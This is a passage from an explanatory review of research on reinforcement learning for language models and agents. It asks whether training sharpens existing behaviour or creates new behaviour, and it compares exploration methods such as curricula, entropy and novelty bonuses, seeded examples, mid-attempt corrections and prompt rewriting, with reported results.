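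Sun and colleagues also tested which other tasks such training helps with. They trained the same starting model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, using 6,000 basic tasks from six families, including one with a moving container and one with gravity. The starting model already solved a few of these tasks, so they used the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

| Test tasks | Success rate after training |
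|---|---|
| Basic, like the training tasks | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special motions, such as perfectly periodic paths | near 0% |

The starting model almost never solved the combined tasks, and training did not include them. Sun and colleagues think programs are unusually easy to combine because a model can write separate parts for gravity and the moving container, then join them. The periodic paths required a different kind of solution, which training did not produce.

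### Agents that search for information

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from models that answer questions without outside help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether sharpening also occurs in agents that can look things up. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use that name in a second search. More attempts don't help if each attempt allows only one search. The researchers therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of searching.

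The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions of each type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. The mathematics problems were a control, because the agent had not trained on them and could not search when solving them.

| Questions | Solved before training | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
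| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when one search depends on another. A net gain of four questions in 100 is weak evidence for this. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and six questions also changed in the control, where training should have had no effect. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22 per cent of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives 10 gained and 2 lost, a split at least that uneven occurring by chance about 4 per cent of the time, but the pooled gain is not specific to dependent searches. A second agent, trained with an extra reward for finding new documents, gained four of the dependent-search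 questions and lost three.

Sixty-four failures are also consistent with a success rate of 4.6 per cent. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the starting model can't solve however many attempts it gets, and their experiment falls far short of testing that. They think training shifted probability among strategies the starting model already had, towards those that more often led to a correct answer, and that the agent didn't invent new ones.

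Their comparison with imitation is more informative. They trained another copy of the model on worked examples for the same 200 questions. On dependent searches, this copy solved 73 of the 100 test questions, fewer than before training. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. In 64 attempts at a question, the copy used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the agent. Training on these examples evidently narrowed the search behaviour more than reinforcement learning did.

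### Exploring through strategies

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy samples its attempts. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy in words. The sampler uses a higher temperature for the strategy than for the rest of the output, so that attempts differ in their plans and not just in details such as where on a button the agent taps. In some attempts, the prompt also includes a strategy that failed earlier on the same task, and the model has to criticise it and propose another. For programming tasks, the prompt includes the error messages too.

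They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 606 hard programming tasks. The starting model solved 69 per cent of them at least once in 2,048 attempts. After ordinary GRPO, the best of the comparison methods, the model succeeded on 64 per cent of single attempts, and with strategies it succeeded on 73 per cent. To average 73 per cent, a model must sometimes solve at least that share of the tasks, so it must have solved at least 4 per cent of them, or about 24, that the starting model had failed 2,048 times. This is better evidence than the net gain of four search questions, because it involves more tasks and far more attempts at each.

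Despite its 2,048 failures, the starting model could still have a success rate of about 0.15 per cent. The comparison also used tasks the model had trained on, so some of the gain could be specific to them. On 228 new programming tasks, single-attempt success rose from 13.5 per cent before training to 22.0 with GRPO and 29.2 with strategies. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to new tasks, but these figures don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same tasks with more attempts.

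Szot and colleagues also tested household tasks in a simulator, phone control and tool use in various apps. In the household tasks, the trained model had a higher success rate with one attempt than the starting model had with many. In the other two, it exceeded the starting model's many-attempt success rate only when it also had many attempts. They then selected 144 programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, though some of these problems may have been easier for the larger model from the start. A 600-million-parameter model gained almost nothing. Szot and colleagues note that the method depends on a model being able to produce useful strategies and carry them out.

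These experiments still base the reward only on the final result, but they change the set of attempts that can receive it. A ceiling measured with ordinary sampling therefore depends on the sampler and prompt as well as the model.

### What counts as new

None of these experiments can show that a behaviour is new in the sense that the starting model gave it a probability of exactly zero, because no number of failed attempts proves that. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given enough attempts. They argue that the starting models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which a developer could actually run. Whether a behaviour counts as new can therefore depend on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. Yue and colleagues also sampled with a top-p cut-off of 0.95, so their counts may leave out some rare solutions.

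A model is also more likely to be right by accident when k is high. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models solved least often. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school word problems and five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The trained model had sound solutions for 23 of 25 and four of six. So lucky guesses can't account for most of the starting model's successes. The starting model also overtakes the trained one at high k in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. However, Wu and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that an attempt should count only if its reasoning is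 correct too, and that reinforcement learning looks more beneficial by this standard.

A low token limit can also make abilities the starting model already had look new. Yang picked out physics problems on which trained models finished more often and were more accurate than the starting models with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models got 68 per cent of attempts right, compared with 44 per cent for the starting models. The starting models reached 80 per cent with 64,000 tokens, so they could already solve many of these problems but had run out of tokens.

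Combinations are harder to judge. The starting model almost never wrote a working program with both gravity and a moving container, so such a program is new as a whole, but its individual steps may not be. Yang looked at individual steps in physics solutions. For problems that the starting model got right in one to four of eight attempts, one language model identified the step that made the trained model's solution succeed, and another searched for that step in the starting model's other attempts. It found all 26 of these steps. A human reader also checked a random sample of steps that had seemed new and confirmed ten as real differences between two solutions, but the starting model had written nine of those ten elsewhere.

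By this standard very little is new, because a long proof also consists of steps that its author had used before. For a developer who needs the whole program, it is usually more useful to ask whether the model can put the steps together. Pass@k addresses that question, as long as the success rate, the number of attempts and the token limit are reported together.

### A threshold in observed successes

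Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the two views describe training runs on either side of one threshold. In their locked-chest game, training mostly strengthened the familiar action when the expected number of successful groups was low, and taught the rare action when that number was high. On this account, whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing behaviour depends on the run, and we should expect to see both results.

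The task mix would make a large difference. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, with 256 problems per update and eight attempts at each. Suppose the model solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts, using a trick that no other problem needs. A set of eight attempts would include a success about once in 125 times, and each problem comes up about once in eight updates, so the first success would take about 1,000 updates on average. Meanwhile, training on easier problems would be moving the shared parameters in other directions.

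Sun and colleagues made 768 attempts per update, all on puzzles that depend on much the same skill. At the same success rate of 1 in 1,000, three updates in the puzzle family would produce about two successes. In the locked-chest game, 35 successful groups gave even odds. Even at 1 in 10,000, the upper limit Sun and colleagues report for the partial-credit stage, their model would collect 35 successes in about 456 updates, close to the 450 it spent before the sudden rise. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the true rate was unknown and changing, and the threshold comes from a different task and much smaller models. Still, the calculation shows that the two sets of results need not conflict. The strategies of Szot and colleagues would also fit if they made successes on hard tasks frequent enough to learn from.

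The steady doubling that Tsilivis and colleagues analysed also looks flat at first and steep later, so a sudden rise alone is not evidence of a threshold. To test the threshold in a large model, researchers would have to count the successful groups in each of many runs and check whether the counts predict which runs learn.

A shortage of successes explains why some rare solutions fail to become common, but not why the first ProRL model lost 163 solutions. Those losses must have another cause, such as competition from solutions that training rewards more often. The agent of Zhai and colleagues is also hard to explain. On dependent searches, its single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 36.3 to 33.5 per cent, while the number of questions it could solve in 64 attempts rose. Reinforcing frequent successes should have raised single-attempt accuracy and reduced the number of questions solved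 in 64 attempts. If the result isn't noise, training made the agent's attempts more varied, which a count of successes doesn't predict.

The threshold also doesn't explain where the first successes come from. Partial credit produced them in one Manufactoria family but not in the harder one, and a developer can't tell from a starting count of zero which outcome to expect.

The bouncing-ball results pose the hardest problem for the threshold. Training included no attempts at the combined tasks, so the count of successes on them would be zero, yet the model learned them. If successes with gravity and with moving containers both count towards the combination, just as switching tools on one obstacle counted towards switching on others, one must explain why they did not also count towards periodic paths, which involve bouncing balls too. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could say in advance which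 successes belonged together because they had written the rules of the game. Without a way to do this for ordinary tasks, one can choose the grouping after seeing the result and so make the threshold fit any outcome.

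## What brings the missing behaviour into the samples?

A developer who has found an exploration gap needs a way to get the first successes. These can come from easier tasks, more random attempts, written examples, help during an attempt or a more forgiving environment. Each method has closed some gaps but not others.

### Easier versions of the task

Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding puzzle uses star graphs, which have a centre and several branches, each a chain of numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connected pairs of nodes and names the centre and the node at the end of one branch. The model has to write out the path between them, such as 4, 2, 7 if the centre is node 4 and the destination is node 7. The right path gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0.

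The hard version has ten branches of length ten. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, made five attempts at each graph, in runs of up to 1,000 updates or 24 hours. A model that chose a branch at random but followed it correctly would succeed about once in ten attempts. This model never succeeded, so it probably made mistakes along the branches as well.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four algorithms on the hard graphs, and success stayed at zero with all of them. All four worked on graphs with three branches of length three, where the starting model already had some success.

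The plain algorithm, Dr. GRPO (GRPO without the division by the standard deviation), had no successes to reinforce. The step-level method, VinePPO, had none either, even when Prakash and Buvanesh sampled more than the usual three completions from each step and trained for about five times as long.

Progress rewards also score each step, but the completions come from a different policy, called the prover. The update for each step is multiplied by

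A(attempt) + 5 × (V(after the step) − V(before the step)),

where V is the prover's success rate from that point. The usual prover is the starting model with four tries at each completion, and on the hard graphs it never succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers. One had trained only on graphs with five branches of length five and solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs. The other had trained on an equal mixture of those graphs and the hard ones and solved about 85 per cent. About 50 to 60 per cent of the steps now had a score other than zero. The policy still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

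A step can help the prover without helping the policy. If a step names the right branch, the prover can finish the path, so the step scores well, but the policy still makes mistakes along the branch. Prakash and Buvanesh think a mismatch between the prover and the policy caused the failure. The provers may also have been too strong, since a prover that nearly always succeeds can't separate good steps from bad ones. They had four tries at each completion, which would raise a 65 per cent success rate to 98 per cent if the tries were independent.

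Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, in the hope of making its attempts more varied. It weights successes and failures according to p, the chance that an attempt fails:

- weight on a success: N p^(N−1) / (1 − p^N);
- weight on a failure: −N (1 − p^(N−1)) / (1 − p^N).

With N = 8 and a failure rate of 99 per cent, a success has a weight of about 97 and a failure about −7. If no sample succeeds, the only training signal is the negative weight on failures. Prakash and Buvanesh examined this on graphs with five branches of length five, which the plain algorithm could solve. Best-of-N training made the answers longer until they consisted of repeated characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

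They blame penalties that become very large when failure is almost certain. But under the formula, the weight on a failure stays between −7 and −8 at any failure rate, and they also limited all weights to between −3 and 3. The large number of failures seems a more likely cause than the size of each penalty.

Changing the training data worked after the new algorithms had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh went back to Dr. GRPO and mixed easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

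| Easier graphs in the mixture | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Solved about 85% |
| Two branches of length five | No improvement |
| Five branches of length two | No improvement |
| All three kinds | Learned to solve them |

In the two mixtures that failed, the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. When the easy graphs had two branches, the model learned to try two and then commit to an answer. When they had branches of length two, it could look up the answer in the list of pairs without having to back out of a wrong branch. The graphs with five branches of length five required it both to follow a branch and to try several. The prover trained only on these graphs could solve most of the hard ones.

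Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach the model skills it can then combine, so it no longer has to search token by token. A rough calculation supports this. Once the model can follow a branch reliably, even choosing a branch at random succeeds once in ten attempts, so 41 per cent of groups of five attempts contain a success.

It is hard to know in advance which easy tasks teach the right skill. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every difficulty available. This worked in their experiments even though only a quarter of the training graphs were hard, but they tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle. The method also needs an easier version of the task that the model can already solve some of the time.

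### Rewarding randomness

When no easier task is available, a developer can make the policy's choices less predictable. The usual tool is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability,

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

and the bonus adds c × H to the objective, where c is a coefficient the developer chooses. For a softmax policy, this gives each behaviour's parameter an extra push of

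c π(a) (−log π(a) − H).

With c = 1, the pushes in the booking example are:

| Behaviour | Push from the reward | Push from the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | −0.00009 | −0.198 |
| Refuse | −0.00001 | +0.198 |
| Ask | +0.0001 | +0.0009 |

The bonus raises the chance of asking about nine times as much as the reward does. Unlike the reward, it can be calculated from the policy's probabilities, so it applies even if the assistant never asks. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the assistant would ask half the time after about 500 updates with the bonus, compared with about 5,700 with the reward alone.

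This works well because the example has only three behaviours. The bonus does not depend on usefulness, so a reply in Latin with a probability of 0.0001 would get the same push as a question. With c = 1, the best policy for the combined objective makes asking e times as probable as each unrewarded behaviour. Asking therefore has a probability of 58 per cent when there are two others, but only 0.27 per cent when there are 1,000. A smaller c improves the final policy but weakens the initial push.

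*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) tested this trade-off in OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A bonus coefficient of 0.01 worked best in early training. Lower values made exploration harder, and higher values did much worse because they made the actions too random. The system still learned without the bonus. At 0.01, the booking assistant's push towards asking would be about 0.000009, less than a tenth of the push from the reward.

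### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers studied this limit of random exploration for years in Atari video games. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) separates games where small random variations are enough to find a high-scoring policy, such as Space Invaders, from harder games where they are not. Montezuma's Revenge is one of the harder games, and it also rarely gives rewards.

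According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. All of this is in the first of 24 rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm that explored by occasionally acting at random, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

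A novelty bonus depends on recognising what is new. In small environments a program can count visits, but in a video game almost every screen differs slightly from the last. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses two neural networks. One, with fixed random parameters, turns each screen into a set of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The predictions are usually poor for unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus.

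An agent can earn this bonus before it scores any points, so training has something to reinforce. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, the method, known as RND, was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally completed the first level.

An agent trained this way still has to find its way back to the edge of the explored area in every attempt. *Go-Explore* (2019) avoids this by keeping an archive of states it has reached, returning to one of them and exploring from there. In the 20-step combination lock with ten actions, an agent that can save each new state needs about 200 tries on average, instead of 10²⁰. The saved states serve the same purpose as the clicks, provided the agent can recognise that a state is new.

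Different versions of *Go-Explore* scored 43,763 and 666,474 on Montezuma's Revenge, with a best score of 18,003,200. *First return, then explore* (2020) gives the human world record as 1.2 million. The comparison with other algorithms is not quite even, because Go-Explore did part of its training without the random disturbances, such as repeated actions, that many of them faced throughout.

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue that training a policy to maximize a novelty bonus is wasteful, because the bonus changes as the agent learns. Their method runs groups of simulated players that choose actions at random and hold them for several steps. When a player loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the player with the most points, breaking ties by novelty, which it measures with RND's prediction error. Exploration failed when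 they removed the novelty measure.

The search produces a successful route but no policy. A second stage trains a policy by starting the agent near the end of the route and moving the starting point back as the agent improves. The trained policies averaged 196,312 points over ten runs, ranging from 130,501 to 263,111. The table compares these scores with earlier results.

| Method | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
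|---|---|
| DQN with random actions | 0 |
| DQN with a count-based novelty bonus | 3,705 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan's method | 196,312 |

Returning to earlier states requires a simulator that can save and restore them, which is often impractical with a physical robot. It is easy with a language model because, as Mhammedi and Cohan point out, restoring a state only means restoring the text so far. Measuring novelty is harder, since a rephrased guess is new text but not a new behaviour. Novelty bonuses did restart the search in MysteryPath, where a new observation usually meant progress along the path.

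### Seeding with examples

Often the developer already knows what the missing behaviour looks like and can show it to the model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

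Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores and were trained for 250 updates under identical conditions. After about 30 updates, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen's final score was about 60 per cent, and Llama's was about 30 per cent.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. As Qwen improved, it checked and backtracked more, whereas Llama did little of either throughout.

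The models differ in many other ways, so this difference alone could not show that the habits mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. With this priming, Llama matched or surpassed Qwen after the same reinforcement learning, as long as the examples included backtracking.

Two controls helped rule out other explanations. One set of examples contained no reasoning, and another replaced it with filler of the same length. Models primed on either set reached only about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers were not enough. Priming on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped showing the behaviours it had started with.

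Priming the model with examples that had wrong answers worked as well as priming it with correct ones, provided the examples showed the same habits. A failed search can still contain a useful check or a sensible change of approach. The priming gave the model a way of searching, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the searches that ended well.

When the examples contained all four habits, the model came to use checking and backtracking more during training and the other two less. Each of those two survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. The examples determine what the policy tries at first, and the reward then affects which habits last.

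The priming examples came from Countdown itself, so they might have taught Llama something specific to the game. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and pages that mostly lacked them. A model rewrote each set as 8.3 million tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Llama reached about Qwen's level after further training on the set with the habits, followed by reinforcement learning. The other set led to limited improvement. This is good evidence that the habits caused the larger improvement in this game, though other tasks may depend on different habits.

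In the booking example, a modest amount of seeding could greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose written examples raise the probability of asking from 0.01 per cent to 5 per cent. About 34 per cent of groups of eight would then contain a question. If the locked-chest threshold applied, the policy would need 35 such groups for an even chance of learning, and it would get them in about 100 groups instead of 44,000.

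### Examples from the model's own successes

The examples don't have to come from another model. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts with three to five instructions, such as formatting rules, and rewarded them for each instruction they followed. Most of the reward came from the easy instructions, and the models hardly improved on some of the hard ones.

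They picked out the types of instruction that the model followed less than half the time and sampled several answers to prompts containing them. If no answer followed the hard instruction, they added a sentence telling the model to focus on it first. They collected 900 successful answers, fine-tuned the model on them once and then began reinforcement learning.

Their second change was to the reward. An attempt earned 15/16 of a point for following an instruction if it was the only one of 16 attempts to do so, but only 4/16 if 12 of them did. An extra reward, with twice the weight, went to attempts that followed pairs of instructions the model rarely managed together. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the models followed every instruction, under the strict version of a test called IFBench.

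| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 27.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| With examples first | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| With examples and the new reward | 44.3 | 48.4 |

The examples have to come first, because a larger reward helps only once there are successes to reward. Not every score improved. On the first turn of a conversation test, using the examples without the new reward lowered the smaller model's score from 81.2 to 78.3.

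This method needs less outside help than having people or a stronger model write examples. It works only if enough sampling or prompting produces a success. It could be used on the booking assistant if the assistant asked a good question when told to.

### Correcting an attempt midway

Full examples can differ greatly from anything the policy would write. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) changes only small parts of an attempt. The policy writes up to 512 tokens of a mathematics solution, or 128 tokens of a program, and a second model reviews them. If the second model finds a mistake, it deletes everything from the first wrong step onwards, writes a correction of up to 64 tokens and lets the policy continue. It can review an attempt up to four times. The reward depends only on the final result.

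GRPO normally assumes that the policy wrote the whole attempt. The standard correction for text from another source uses ratios between the two models' probabilities, which can become unstable when multiplied over a long answer. Chen and colleagues instead adjust the policy to fit

β log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) = r(y) − b,

where y is the attempt, b is the average reward of uncorrected attempts at the same problem, and β controls how far the policy may move. After an initial phase they switch the judge off, and ordinary reinforcement learning takes over.

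The formula also suggests why a very unlikely correction may not be learnable. Suppose β is 0.2, a corrected attempt scores 1, and all the uncorrected ones score 0. A perfect fit multiplies the corrected attempt's probability by e⁵, or about 148. If that probability started at 1 in 100,000, it would rise to about 1 in 700, and ordinary sampling could soon find the attempt. If it started at 10⁻¹², it would rise only to about 10⁻¹⁰, and the policy would still almost never produce the attempt without help.

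Chen and colleagues describe the limit with two thresholds. Ordinary sampling finds correct answers with a probability above ε_seen, and training can learn from answers above a lower threshold, ε_learn. If the policy gives every correct next token a probability of at least ν, then correcting N tokens can reveal answers with a probability as low as

ε_seen × ν^N.

For example, let ε_seen be 0.001, ν be 0.01 and ε_learn be 10⁻⁸. Correcting two tokens can reveal answers with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷, which training can still use, but correcting three can reveal answers at 10⁻⁹, which may be too unlikely for training to use. The argument assumes, but does not prove, that a learning threshold exists.

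Their experiments fit this account. Results were best when the judge wrote roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. When it wrote much more, the model did worse than with no corrections. A stronger judge from another model family did not consistently help, perhaps because its wording was less likely under the policy. But more corrections also give the judge more chances to be wrong, so low probability under the policy may not be the only reason that too many corrections hurt.

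The table gives average scores on three mathematics and three programming tests. The judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 43.1 and 63.2 by itself.

| Training | 1.7B model, mathematics | 1.7B model, code | 4B model, mathematics | 4B model, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 17.7 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Full solutions from the judge, then GRPO | 25.2 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 70.8 |
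| Local corrections (MInTRL) | 35.5 | 62.0 | 55.7 | 72.6 |

Corrections helped most in mathematics with the smaller model, which had made the least progress under GRPO. The larger model learned a lot of mathematics without them. Chen and colleagues report each method's scores from the training checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

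The MInTRL figures come from a version that treats each corrected token as if the policy had already given it a fixed probability. This greatly raises the fit's target for tokens to which the policy gives very low probability. The formula implies that it can also make such a correction more likely even when the attempt fails, so some of the gain may come from copying the judge. Without this change, MInTRL still beat GRPO with the smaller model, scoring 29.6 in mathematics, but fell slightly below it with the larger one.

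The judge does not have to be a stronger model. In another experiment, it was the starting model itself, given extra information that the policy did not have. The average mathematics score was 52.3 with corrections, compared with 47.3 with GRPO.

### Rewriting the prompt

Changing the prompt can change a policy's whole attempt without anyone writing part of that attempt. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, mainly with robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. A second model uses recordings of failed attempts to identify what went wrong and rewrite the instruction.

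In one simulated task, a robot arm told to "close the microwave" picked up a nearby mug instead, apparently because its training had included putting a similar mug into a microwave. When the instruction was changed to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the arm pushed the door closed. The policy's parameters had not changed, so the arm could already make the right movement.

The reward depends on the original task, not the new wording, so even an odd or inaccurate instruction is useful if it leads to success. But the policy must eventually succeed with the original instruction, so Jiang and colleagues use it more often as the policy improves. They also apply each update to the average of the action's log-probabilities under the original and new wording.

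Averaging the logarithms matters when the two probabilities are far apart. Suppose the booking assistant asks a question with probability 0.5 under a new prompt and 0.0001 under the original. If the update averaged the probabilities themselves, only 0.02 per cent of its weight would fall on the original prompt. Averaging the logarithms gives each prompt half the weight.

Jiang and colleagues report three simulated tasks on which the robot never succeeded under the original instruction before training. The figures are percentage success rates at the start, after 30 updates and after 120.

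| Exploration method | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0, 65, 94 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Random changes to parameters | 0, 0, 0 | 33, 8, 0 | 47, 41, 0 |
| Novelty bonus (RND) | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rewritten prompts | 24, 99, 100 | 4, 30, 78 | 0, 0, 82 |

These tasks were chosen as illustrations, so the table does not show typical gains. Random changes to the parameters produced many early successes on two of the tasks, but the policy lost them during training. On task C, rewritten prompts produced no successes at first either. The policy was training on several tasks at once, so its later success could have come from a skill learned on another task.

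Feedback from failed attempts was important. Random paraphrases of the instruction also varied the prompt, but they did only about as well as random actions. The benefits were smaller with language models. On programming problems, rewritten prompts sped up early learning, but ordinary training had better final results. On a set of mathematics problems, the two methods had equal final results.

The method can only bring out movements or skills the policy already has. It therefore suits the booking assistant, which can presumably write a question when asked to. It is a poor match for the star graphs if the model can't yet follow a branch.

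### Making the environment easier

Dota 2 contains a powerful creature called Roshan, which stays in one place and fights anyone who challenges it. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five was too weak to beat Roshan early in training. By the time it was strong enough, it would already have learned never to go near the creature. The penalised agents in MysteryPath similarly learned to avoid falls before they could benefit from them.

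The developers therefore set Roshan's health at random in each training game, between zero and its full value. If all values were equally likely, Roshan would have less than a tenth of its normal health in one game in ten. Even a weak team could sometimes beat Roshan in those games, so approaching it there would have a positive advantage from the start of training. Games in which Roshan had more health would let the system gradually extend the skill to the full fight.

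Berner and colleagues explain the reasoning but don't report a comparison with Roshan at full health throughout, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A similar idea helped less than they had expected. The five players tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere, so the developers assigned players to paths at random and penalised them for leaving. They later compared early training with and without this rule and found little difference.

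### What each route needs

The routes differ mainly in what they ask of the developer.

| Route | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | A related task the model sometimes solves | The easy task needs a simpler skill, which does not carry over |
| Entropy bonus | Only a coefficient | Useless rare actions gain as much as useful ones |
| Novelty bonus | A good measure of what is new | The agent finds new situations that do not help |
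| Returning to earlier states | A simulator that can restore them | Restoring is impractical, or the search can't tell progress from mere change |
| Written examples | Someone, or some model, that can show the behaviour | The policy copies a narrow version or loses useful habits |
| Corrected attempts | A judge that can find and repair mistakes | The corrections are wrong, or too unlikely for the policy to learn |
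| Rewritten prompts | A skill the policy already has | No prompt brings it out, or it does not carry over to the original prompt |
| Easier environment | Control over the environment | The policy learns only the easy version |

For the booking assistant, I expect written examples or a rewritten prompt to work best, since a developer can easily write a clarifying question and the model probably can too. An entropy bonus would take less effort but would also encourage thousands of useless replies. For the star graphs, a developer could write out full searches. Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately excluded this option to study training without examples. Their mixture of graphs is a good choice when easier tasks are simple to generate and good solutions are hard to write.

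Most experiments compare one route with ordinary training, so there is little direct evidence on which route is best. In MInTRL's comparison, local corrections did better than full examples, but by only about 2 points in programming. Novelty bonuses did worse than rewritten prompts in the robot tasks, but they have a much stronger record in Montezuma's Revenge. A robot arm can reach many unfamiliar positions without getting closer to shutting a door, while a new room in the game is usually a step towards the next reward.

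Most of this help is unavailable once training ends. The assistant's users won't add a sentence telling it to ask questions, and Roshan has full health in a real match. So developers must measure success without the help as training goes on. Chen and colleagues did this by comparing corrected attempts with uncorrected ones from the same policy. The corrected attempts earned clearly more reward at first, but the difference shrank towards zero as the policy learned to succeed by itself.
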